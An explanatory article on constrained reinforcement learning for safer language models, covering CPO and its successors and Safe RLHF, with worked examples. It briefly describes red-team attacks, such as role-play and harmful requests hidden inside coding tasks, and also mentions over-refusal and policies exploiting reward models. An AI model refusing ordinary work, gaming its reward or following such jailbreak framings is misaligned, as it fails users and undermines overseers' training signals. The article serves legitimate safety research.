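# Constrained Policy Optimisation and Offline Updates for Safer Language Model Outputs

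## The fine-tuning problem and the terms needed to follow it

Constrained policy optimisation trains a model to score as highly as possible on one measure while keeping a second measure under a set limit. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them. Achiam, Held and colleagues developed the method of that name in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots that had to learn to move without breaking safety limits. For a language model, the measure to raise is usually helpfulness and the measure to limit is harm.

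Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers usually add limits on harm at this last stage. Some methods need the model to keep writing new responses while it trains. Others use a fixed dataset, which is simpler but doesn't include the model's newest behaviour.

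### A request where help and harm conflict

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge reliably from 25 metres away. A fireworks crew might well ask this, but so might someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full, then refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. The later GPT-5 withheld the numbers and pointed the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets.

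To score these responses in training, Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. The strength of this method is that a definite violation earns zero, however useful it is. Scores for borderline cases are harder to interpret. If a full answer gets 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and a guarded answer gets 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, both score 0.5. An average of 0.5 over thousands of prompts could therefore describe either a model that is very useful but somewhat unsafe or one that is perfectly safe but half as useful.

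Ordinary RLHF has the same difficulty, because it generally trains one score for both goals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways this goes wrong: models that favour safety refuse too much, and models that favour helpfulness produce unsafe outputs. The constrained approach starts by keeping a separate score for each goal.

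### Policies, responses and preference pairs

A prompt, x, is the text a user sends, and a response, y, is the text the model writes back. The model is a policy, π, which is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, π(y|x). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this probability as the product of the response's token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Running the model means sampling from the policy, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

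A candidate output is a response sampled from the model before any filtering or selection. A product may then block or re-rank what the model writes, but training acts on the candidate outputs. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before the update, typically the one that supervised fine-tuning produced.

The reward, r(x, y), measures how helpful a response is. The cost, c(x, y), measures how harmful it is, and higher values are worse. Nobody can write down a formula for either, so developers learn both from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one an annotator chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The annotator prefers another model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking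 a recent source.

Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between their rewards into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a chance of about 73%, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset. Chittepu and colleagues fit their cost model with the same formula, on pairs in which annotators marked the more harmful response.

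The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. The amount added can even differ between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The best policy for the reward stays the same under these shifts, but a limit compares the cost with a fixed number, and preference pairs alone do not determine where zero lies. Setting the zero point requires other information, such as labels that mark single responses as safe or unsafe. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected such labels for *Safe RLHF*, which brought constrained reinforcement learning to RLHF.

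### From the usual objective to a constrained one

With a reward model in hand, the usual RLHF objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is an average over prompts from the training mix and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. The KL strength, β, sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Developers use the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy free to drift can exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better.

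The constrained problem adds the second score:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest average cost the constraint allows. The KL term can stay in the objective as a penalty, or it can become a second constraint with its own limit. Because τ limits only the average cost, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still write some very harmful responses, provided enough of the others are harmless.

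Reinforcement learning has a general framework for such problems, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with chance playing a part. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total under the policy. In Achiam and colleagues' formulation, a policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Their motivating example is a factory robot arm that could injure people nearby while it is still learning.

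*GEM* (2025), which describes a set of training environments for language-model agents, lists three choices for what counts as an action when the system writes text: a single token, a whole response, or a whole interaction of several turns. Standard RLHF for chat models can treat the whole response as the action and the prompt as the state. The episode ends after that response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a single-step decision problem.

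The simplification is sound for a chat model because nothing outside the model intervenes while it writes, so each new state is the old text plus one token. The reward and cost models score only the finished response, so there are no intermediate costs to add up, and the expected total in the general framework reduces to E[c]. Training still adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

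The single-step view fits agents less well, because an agent runs a command, reads the result and acts again. The harm may lie in the sequence more than in any single message. One can keep the single step by treating the entire interaction as one action and leaving the tools' output out of the training loss, an approach that *GEM* also describes. However, one score for the whole interaction does not identify which message caused the harm.

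### Why set a limit and not a penalty?

An easier way to use two scores is to fix a weight λ and maximise E[r] − λE[c]. The weight sets how much extra help offsets one unit of harm, and someone has to guess it.

Suppose that, for the fireworks request, the full answer has reward 5 and cost 3, and the guarded answer has reward 2 and cost −1. The full answer then scores 5 − 3λ and the guarded one 2 + λ, so they tie at λ = 0.75. At 0.7 training favours the full answer, and at 0.8 the guarded one. Reward and cost come from separately fitted models and share no unit, so it is hard to see how anyone would know in advance which side of 0.75 to choose. The developer learns the resulting average cost only after training, whereas with a limit they choose that number directly.

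Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for limits wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, and their practical evidence is fairly strong. A search over fixed penalties took seven full training runs to produce a network with half its parameters removed, where a constrained method can do it in one. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class was meant to be 70%, none of the penalties they tried reached the target, while an adjustable weight reached it across a wide range of settings. For language models, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as their adjustable one.

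Ramirez and colleagues also argue that τ is better for accountability than λ. Lowering λ relaxes a safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Raising τ visibly changes a stated standard, and anyone with access to the model can check whether the model meets it.

Their theoretical objection is that sometimes no fixed penalty works. They show this by minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x under a limit between 0 and 1. Any penalty weight below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 pushes sin x to zero, which is lower than the limit requires. This seems their weakest argument when applied to language models, at least in theory. E[r] and E[c] are both linear in the probabilities that the policy assigns, so the problem would be convex if training could reach every possible assignment, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a correct weight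 generally exists in convex problems. Real networks cannot reach every assignment, so the objection still has some force, but the bigger problem is that nobody knows the correct weight beforehand. Many constrained methods therefore learn λ as a multiplier during training, raising it when the average cost exceeds τ and lowering it when the cost is below τ.

Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty may still suit the problem better than a limit when harm is one soft preference among several. They also concede that a limit that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

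### Online, off-policy, iterated and offline updates

Both E[r] and E[c] are averages over responses, so every method needs a source of responses. Zhao and colleagues separate who wrote the responses from when they were collected, two questions that are easy to confuse. An update is on-policy if the current model wrote the responses, and off-policy if they came from an earlier version, another model or a person. Training is online if collection continues while it runs, and offline if collection ended before it began.

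| Update | Responses it uses | When sampling happens |
|---|---|---|
| Online | The current model's own | Throughout training, from the latest model |
| Off-policy | Those of earlier versions, other models or people | Before training, or during it with older responses still in use |
| Iterated | Those of the model as it stood when the round began | In one large batch per round |
| Offline | A fixed dataset from any source | Never during training |

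The rows overlap. Offline updates are off-policy in practice, because even a dataset the model generated itself no longer matches its current policy after the first few training steps. But off-policy updates need not be offline. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the classic off-policy set-up as a growing store of experience to which each new version of the policy adds.

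*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the range from offline to online training with a single number, s. One copy of the model writes responses while another is trained, and s is the number of training steps between updates that make the writing copy match the trained one. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when the writing copy is never updated. Values such as 10 or 100 give something in between, which the paper calls semi-online. Iterated training is closer to offline, since *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes it as collecting data in batches the size of a whole dataset, with possibly large changes to the policy between batches.

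Researchers differ in how they use "online" and "offline". *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some class RLHF as offline if its reward model stays fixed, because they don't consider a fixed model a substitute for a live environment. The more common usage, which the survey also adopts, classes RLHF as online and direct preference optimisation (DPO) as offline. DPO trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling.

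### New prompts and new responses

The training distribution is the mix of prompts and responses on which developers fitted the models and measured the constraint. A policy can leave this distribution in two ways. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested each separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Under prompt shift, the prompts change. To test this, the researchers trained scoring models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the prompts come from the same source but a different model writes the responses.

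Response shift also arises within a single training run. Online updates train the policy on its current responses, but the reward and cost models were trained on older ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that as the policy changes, its responses drift from the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores can then become miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

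Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the two shifts into one inequality. In simplified form:

average scoring error in use ≤ (prompt factor) × (response factor) × (typical error on the training distribution)

Each factor equals 1 when nothing has shifted, and grows when something rare in training becomes common in use. Suppose questions about explosives make up 1% of the training prompts and 10% of the prompts in use, while the other prompts keep the same proportions relative to each other. The prompt factor is then about 1.35. If these questions made up only 0.1% of the training prompts, the factor would be about 3.3, and if they were missing, the bound would give no guarantee. Tang and colleagues prove the bound for reward models, but their argument uses only the squared error of the scores, so it should carry over to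 a cost model. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error may be much smaller.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which tends to limit the response factor when the training responses came from the reference model. The prompt factor depends on what users type, and β does not affect it.

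## Constrained policy optimisation: one trust-region step at a time

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) also keeps each new policy close to an older one, in this case the policy from the previous training step rather than a fixed reference model. Before each update, one would like to know whether the new policy will break the limit, but all the data come from the current policy, so the answer has to be a prediction. Keeping the two policies close makes that prediction reliable. Achiam and colleagues worked out how wrong it can be and based their algorithm on the result.

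### Predicting a new policy's cost from old data

A robot acts over many steps, so CPO limits a total cost. Later costs count for less: a cost t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. The constraint is:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ τ

The cost advantage, A_c(s, a), is the extra total cost that follows when the robot takes action a in state s instead of acting there as π usually would. If a new policy π′ replaces π, the total changes by exactly:

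J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes in them. Weighting each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s) corrects for the difference in actions, because those that π′ takes more often than π count for more. The difference in states is harder to correct, because a robot that has learned to run reaches places that the slower version never reached. CPO uses the states that π visited instead. The resulting estimate of the new policy's cost, called the surrogate, needs only current samples.

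The surrogate is wrong to the extent that the two policies visit different states. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any state. Achiam and colleagues show that the error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two state distributions. They then show that this distance is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation between the policies, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Together:

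J_c(π′) ≤ surrogate + (2γε / (1 − γ)²) × average D_TV

Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state, which is very hard to estimate from samples. An average is easy to estimate, and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the 2015 method that CPO extends, already limited an average KL divergence. A standard inequality says that the average D_TV is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. So if an update keeps the surrogate at or below τ and the average KL divergence at or below δ, then:

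J_c(π′) ≤ τ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The same argument limits how much reward one update can lose.

Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update, which adds the error term to the surrogate before comparing it with τ and in theory never exceeds the limit. They don't use it because with γ close to 1 the error term is so large that the steps would be tiny. CPO instead caps the KL divergence at δ, so an update may exceed the limit.

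### One update, worked through

At each step, CPO runs the current policy, estimates the two surrogates, and looks for the policy with the highest reward surrogate among those that meet the limit and lie inside the trust region. Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so the algorithm uses local approximations. Write x for the change in the network's parameters, g for the gradient of the reward, and b for the gradient of the cost. The problem becomes:

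maximise gᵀx subject to bᵀx ≤ τ − J_c(π) and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Reward and cost are now linear in x. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation, because both it and its gradient are zero at the current policy. H is its matrix of second derivatives. The solution has the form:

x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb)

Here λ is the multiplier on cost, and η is a second multiplier that sets the step length. CPO finds both by solving the dual problem, which has one unknown for each cost limit and one for the trust region, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

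Consider a policy with two parameters, where H is the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.2, and the current cost is 0.1 below the limit. Without the cost limit, the best step would be (0.141, 0.141), but this would raise the predicted cost by 0.141 and exceed the limit. The constrained step is (0.1, 0.173), which raises the predicted cost by exactly 0.1 and puts the rest of the movement into the parameter that doesn't affect cost. Its predicted reward gain is about 3% smaller. The multipliers are λ = 0.42 and η = 5.77. If the current cost were more than 0.141 below the limit, the limit would not affect the step and λ would be zero.

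Now suppose the current cost is 0.3 above the limit. Getting back under it requires moving the first parameter by −0.3, but the trust region reaches only to −0.2, so no feasible step exists. CPO then switches to a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

In the example this is (−0.2, 0). If the linear estimate is accurate, the excess falls to 0.1 and the next update is feasible again. That update is (−0.1, 0.173), with λ = 1.58. The right multiplier can therefore change a lot within a few updates, which is why CPO computes it afresh each time. (Anyone implementing the method should know that the closed-form solution in the paper's appendix leaves out the ½ in the trust region, so its δ has to be doubled to match.)

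The last stage is a backtracking line search. Because the proposed step comes from approximations, it may break the surrogate limit or leave the trust region when the algorithm checks both conditions without those approximations. The algorithm shortens the step until the sample estimates satisfy both. This detects errors due to curvature, but not those due to an unlucky sample or a shift to new states, because the search reuses the same data.

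### How much the guarantee is worth

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by √0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, with limits between 0.1 and 10. With the same ε, those settings would allow an overshoot of about 560. Shrinking the trust region reduces the overshoot slowly, because the overshoot depends on the square root of δ. Reducing it from 140 to 1 would require a δ nearly 20,000 times smaller. The bound explains why small steps are safer, but evidence that CPO keeps to its limits has to come from experiments.

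For a chat model, the theory looks better at first. Treating the whole response as a single action lets us set γ to 0, which makes the error term vanish. Users supply the prompts, and a policy update does not change which prompts arrive in training. The surrogate then exactly equals the new policy's E[c], given unlimited samples and a correct cost score.

Several sources of error remain. E[c] is linear in the probabilities of responses but not in the network's parameters, so the linear approximation can be inaccurate. The cost model may score responses wrongly, and the prompts in use may differ from those in training. Sampling error can also be large, because the weight on a recorded response is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the weight on that response rises about 21,000-fold, and a few responses can dominate the estimate.

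Language-model training usually avoids such weights by treating each token as an action. This brings back the state-shift error, because the model picks each later token in a state made up of the earlier ones. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the error, which comes from ignoring how the update changes the probabilities of later tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error that contains the factor T(T − 1), where T is the number of tokens. This factor is zero for a single action and grows roughly with the square of the length.

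In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the error bounds for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their own best bound reduces this to 8.2, or 4.1 if total variation is also known to be small, but even 4.1 is larger than the whole range of the reward. Both papers study rewards, but their arguments use only the size of the score, so they should apply equally to a cost.

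### The robot experiments

Achiam and colleagues used two kinds of task, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a narrower safe zone. In Gather, it earns 10 for each green apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. They trained a simple point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. The policies were small networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. TRPO, which doesn't enforce the cost limits, exceeded them, so the constraints did restrict what the robots could do.

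CPO brought the cost to roughly the limit in all five settings and held it there. The main comparison was with primal-dual training, which adjusts the multiplier gradually:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + α(J_c(π) − τ))

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly λ adjusts. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the primal-dual runs used the same trust-region steps and the better of two learning rates. These runs usually ended up within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle, the cost was roughly acceptable until the ant learned to run, around iteration 350. It then spiked because λ could not rise fast enough to match the new behaviour. Starting λ at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks kept the cost down but could sharply reduce the reward.

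Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, the robot accumulated enormous costs in pursuit of reward when the penalty weight was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

The results for CPO look slightly better than they are because, in every setting except Point-Gather, the algorithm limited a shaped cost rather than the true cost. The shaped cost adds to the true cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, usually within 20 steps. Shaping therefore raises the cost before the robot enters an unsafe state and turns a rare signal into a smoother one. It also builds in a safety margin, since the shaped cost is never lower than the true one. The near-exact tracking of the limit refers mostly to the shaped cost. Without shaping, CPO slightly exceeded the true limit, and shaping almost entirely removed these violations.

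### What later methods repair

The recovery step ignores reward, and *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) argues that it can slow learning. The paper's early alternative, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised limit. In the worked example with an excess of 0.3, PCPO moves to (0.141, 0.141) and then to (−0.3, 0.141), which meets the limit in one update.

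But that step has length 0.33, well outside the trust region of radius 0.2, so the local estimates are less reliable. The paper's worst-case bound therefore grows when the starting policy is over the limit. The trade-off still seems worthwhile in practice. On two robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward.

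*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the infeasible case in a different way. Its method, FCPO, lets the update exceed the surrogate limit but adds a penalty of σ for each unit of excess, so every update has a solution. When the constrained problem has a solution, FCPO gives the same one if σ is at least as large as the correct multiplier. In the example, σ = 5 gives the ordinary CPO step when there is slack. With an excess of 0.3, it gives (−0.194, 0.049), which lowers the cost almost as fast as recovery does and gives up less reward (a predicted loss of 0.145 against 0.2). Unlike the fixed penalties above, σ only needs to be large enough, and values from 5 to 40 gave similar results.

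Across eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, FCPO's average cost was within the limit in six and CPO's in four. CPO's count is uncertain because its results in one task match another method's to the last digit, which is probably a copying error. Some runs can also exceed the limit even when the average is within it. In PointCircle, FCPO's average cost was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.2. Costs in this task cannot be negative, so a spread that wide is possible only if some runs went over 25.

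C-TRPO addresses a weakness in CPO that appears even when every step is feasible. The limit has no effect until the policy is close enough to cross it in one step. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, observe that noisy cost estimates then carry the policy over the limit, after which it recovers, returns and crosses again. They add a barrier to the trust region's measure of distance, so that a move towards the limit counts as longer when the policy is already close to it. With their recommended settings and a slack of 0.1, the example step becomes (0.017, 0.192), almost parallel to the boundary.

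If the policy crosses the limit, C-TRPO keeps lowering the cost until it reaches 80% of the limit, so that the policy does not stay right at the limit. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks. On average, C-TRPO finished within the limit, unlike CPO, and its rewards were competitive with the best. Its total violation during training was also well below that of the other high-reward methods. In theory, the barrier makes violations impossible, but only if the policy starts out safe and the distance is computed exactly. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the distance, so violations still occur.

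The table gives the step that each method would take in the worked example, solving its approximate problem exactly.

| Method | Cost 0.1 below the limit | Cost 0.3 above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | (0.1, 0.173) | (−0.2, 0) |
| PCPO | (0.1, 0.141) | (−0.3, 0.141) |
| FCPO, σ = 5 | (0.1, 0.173) | (−0.194, 0.049) |
| C-TRPO | (0.017, 0.192) | (−0.2, 0) |

All four limit only the average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds τ. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value for any distribution with a known mean and variance. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 2% this way requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below τ. The method estimates both the mean and the variance and uses them in a CPO-style step.

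This is very cautious, but assuming a normal distribution would have been far too optimistic. In one task, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance predicted violations in about one episode in a billion, but the actual rate was about 0.2%.

With a 2% target, the method averaged violation rates of 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% on three tasks. CPO, which in this test limited the share of episodes over τ, averaged between 3% and 6%. The lower violation rates came with lower reward, at 81 against CPO's 203 in the first task and 0.67 against 0.96 in the third. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound to their method, but the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their experiments used undiscounted costs, so the bound offers no assurance about the results they report.

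### Why the exact step is costly for a language model

The matrix H has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. TRPO and CPO avoid building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. This is manageable for policies with thousands of parameters, but Sun and colleagues report that CPO's second-order calculations still made runs take 22–32% longer.

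The extra memory and computation are much harder to accept at the scale of a language model. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts five working vectors, each as large as the model. At four bytes per number, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 140 GB for these vectors, on top of the memory training already uses. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a backward pass, which calculates a gradient, and TRPO runs ten iterations per update. CPO needs H⁻¹b as well as H⁻¹g, which roughly doubles the work. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the line search adds further evaluations of the policy.

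Most language-model training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead, which needs only ordinary gradients. PPO computes the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, PPO clips the objective so that moving further in that direction brings no gain. Clipping is a rough substitute for a trust region, as Qi and colleagues show with two cases. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which triggers clipping even though little probability has moved. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves much more probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which is still within the range.

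The latter case could matter a good deal for safety. If the likely token opens a refusal to a dangerous request, the chance that the response opens differently has risen from 1% to 20%, and the clip on that token has not prevented it. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence, which made training more stable in their experiments on mathematical reasoning. Their method is closer to a real trust region, but it does not add a cost limit. To limit cost, language-model methods such as Safe RLHF mostly rely on a gradually adjusted λ, much like the primal-dual training that lagged behind CPO on the robots.

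## Fine-tuning with a reward, a cost and an adjustable penalty

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, is the founding example of constrained fine-tuning for language models. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they collected new labels, fitted new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy with PPO while adjusting the multiplier on the cost.

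### Separate labels for help and harm

Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Annotators then compare responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer wins on helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks wins on harmlessness.

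With a single overall ranking, each annotator has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. When Dai and colleagues tried a single ranking, annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. Separate rankings raised agreement to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The gain is modest, and the labels are still noisy, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

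The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model needs a longer loss, because it has to learn a zero point as well as an order. Write y₁ for the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ for the other, and let s be +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The loss for the pair is:

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ c(x, y₂))

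The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. If the cost model is accurate, a cost of 2 therefore means an 88% chance that annotators would mark the response unsafe, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance.

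The rankings seem to matter as well as the labels. When the researchers used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

### From every response to the average

The paper first states the problem with a limit on every response:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

No ordinary language model can meet this limit exactly, because it gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability. Dai and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning struggles to guarantee the limit, and they replace it with one on the average cost, E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

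This can allow many unsafe responses. Suppose that every unsafe response has a cost of 5 and every safe one has a cost of −5. Half of the responses could then be unsafe with τ = 0, the value used in the first round, and 20% could be unsafe with τ = −3, the value used in the second and third rounds.

### One training cycle

The next step combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one expression:

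min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[r] − λ(E[c] − τ)

Training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity and the multiplier λ to lower it, so λ rises whenever the average cost is above τ.

A cycle begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes two responses to each, and the reward and cost models score the finished text. PPO also needs running predictions of both scores while the response is still incomplete. Comparing the predictions with the actual scores gives each token a reward advantage, A_r, and a cost advantage, A_c. These measure how much the token raised or lowered the expected score. The policy update then weighs one against the other:

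A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a token makes the response both more helpful and more harmful, with A_r = 1 and A_c = 2. At λ = 0.25 the combined advantage is 0.4, so training makes the token more likely. At λ = 1 it is −0.5, so training makes the token less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing as λ rises, but it would also weaken the KL penalty if that penalty were only in the reward. Dai and colleagues therefore put half of the penalty in the reward and half in the cost. Once the cost is multiplied by λ, the coefficients of the two halves add up to (β/2)(1 + λ), so dividing by 1 + λ leaves β/2 for any λ.

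The formula printed in the paper clips the reward and cost terms separately. PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, which is cautious for a quantity that training raises but incautious for one that it lowers, such as cost. If the formula is followed literally, the cost term could keep pushing a token's probability down after its ratio had left the permitted range of 0.9 to 1.1. Clipping the combined advantage once avoids this and gives the same gradient at the start of each update.

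The cycle ends with the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + αλ_old(average cost − τ)

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero. The average cost is a moving average of recent scores, so one unusual batch has little effect. The table shows three updates with the settings from the third round (τ = −3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1). The average costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | Excess over τ | ln λ afterwards | λ afterwards | Share of weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ) |
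|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.080 | 1.083 | 52.0% |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.123 | 1.131 | 53.1% |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | 0.078 | 1.081 | 52.0% |

At the second update the cost is falling, but λ keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit. By the third update the model has overshot, with its cost now below the limit, and λ is only starting to fall.

### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

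From the second round on, the researchers also attacked their own latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. Some attacks used role-play, and others hid the harmful request inside a harmless-looking task. For example, the first-round model would not judge people by race when asked directly, but it could be led to write a Python program that did so. The third-round model refused to write the program.

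Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Dai and colleagues built the evaluation set themselves from prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts held out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points higher on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, using the Elo scale used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model with these gains would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

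This is a large improvement, but the multiplier is only one possible cause. Alpaca-7B was an easy model to make safer, and each round added new labels and prompts as well as more training. The evaluation prompts also resembled the training prompts, particularly those from the same rounds of attacks.

Two comparisons test the method more directly. In the first, the researchers collected a single overall ranking of the round-one responses and used it to run ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In the second, they tested seven fixed weights on cost, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model lost too much helpfulness with weights of 5, 10 and 100, and too much safety with weights of 0.01 and 0.5. Weights of 1 and 2 came closest to the adjustable multiplier but still performed worse.

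The second comparison does not show that every fixed weight would do worse than the adjustable one. It covered only seven values across four orders of magnitude, and an untested weight between 0.5 and 2 might have done as well. All of these results come from one small 2023 model in single-turn conversations.

### Why the multiplier lags and oscillates

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier only slightly at each update, based only on costs the model has already incurred. The multiplier can therefore lag behind a fast-changing policy, as happened when Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated ant with a primal-dual method.

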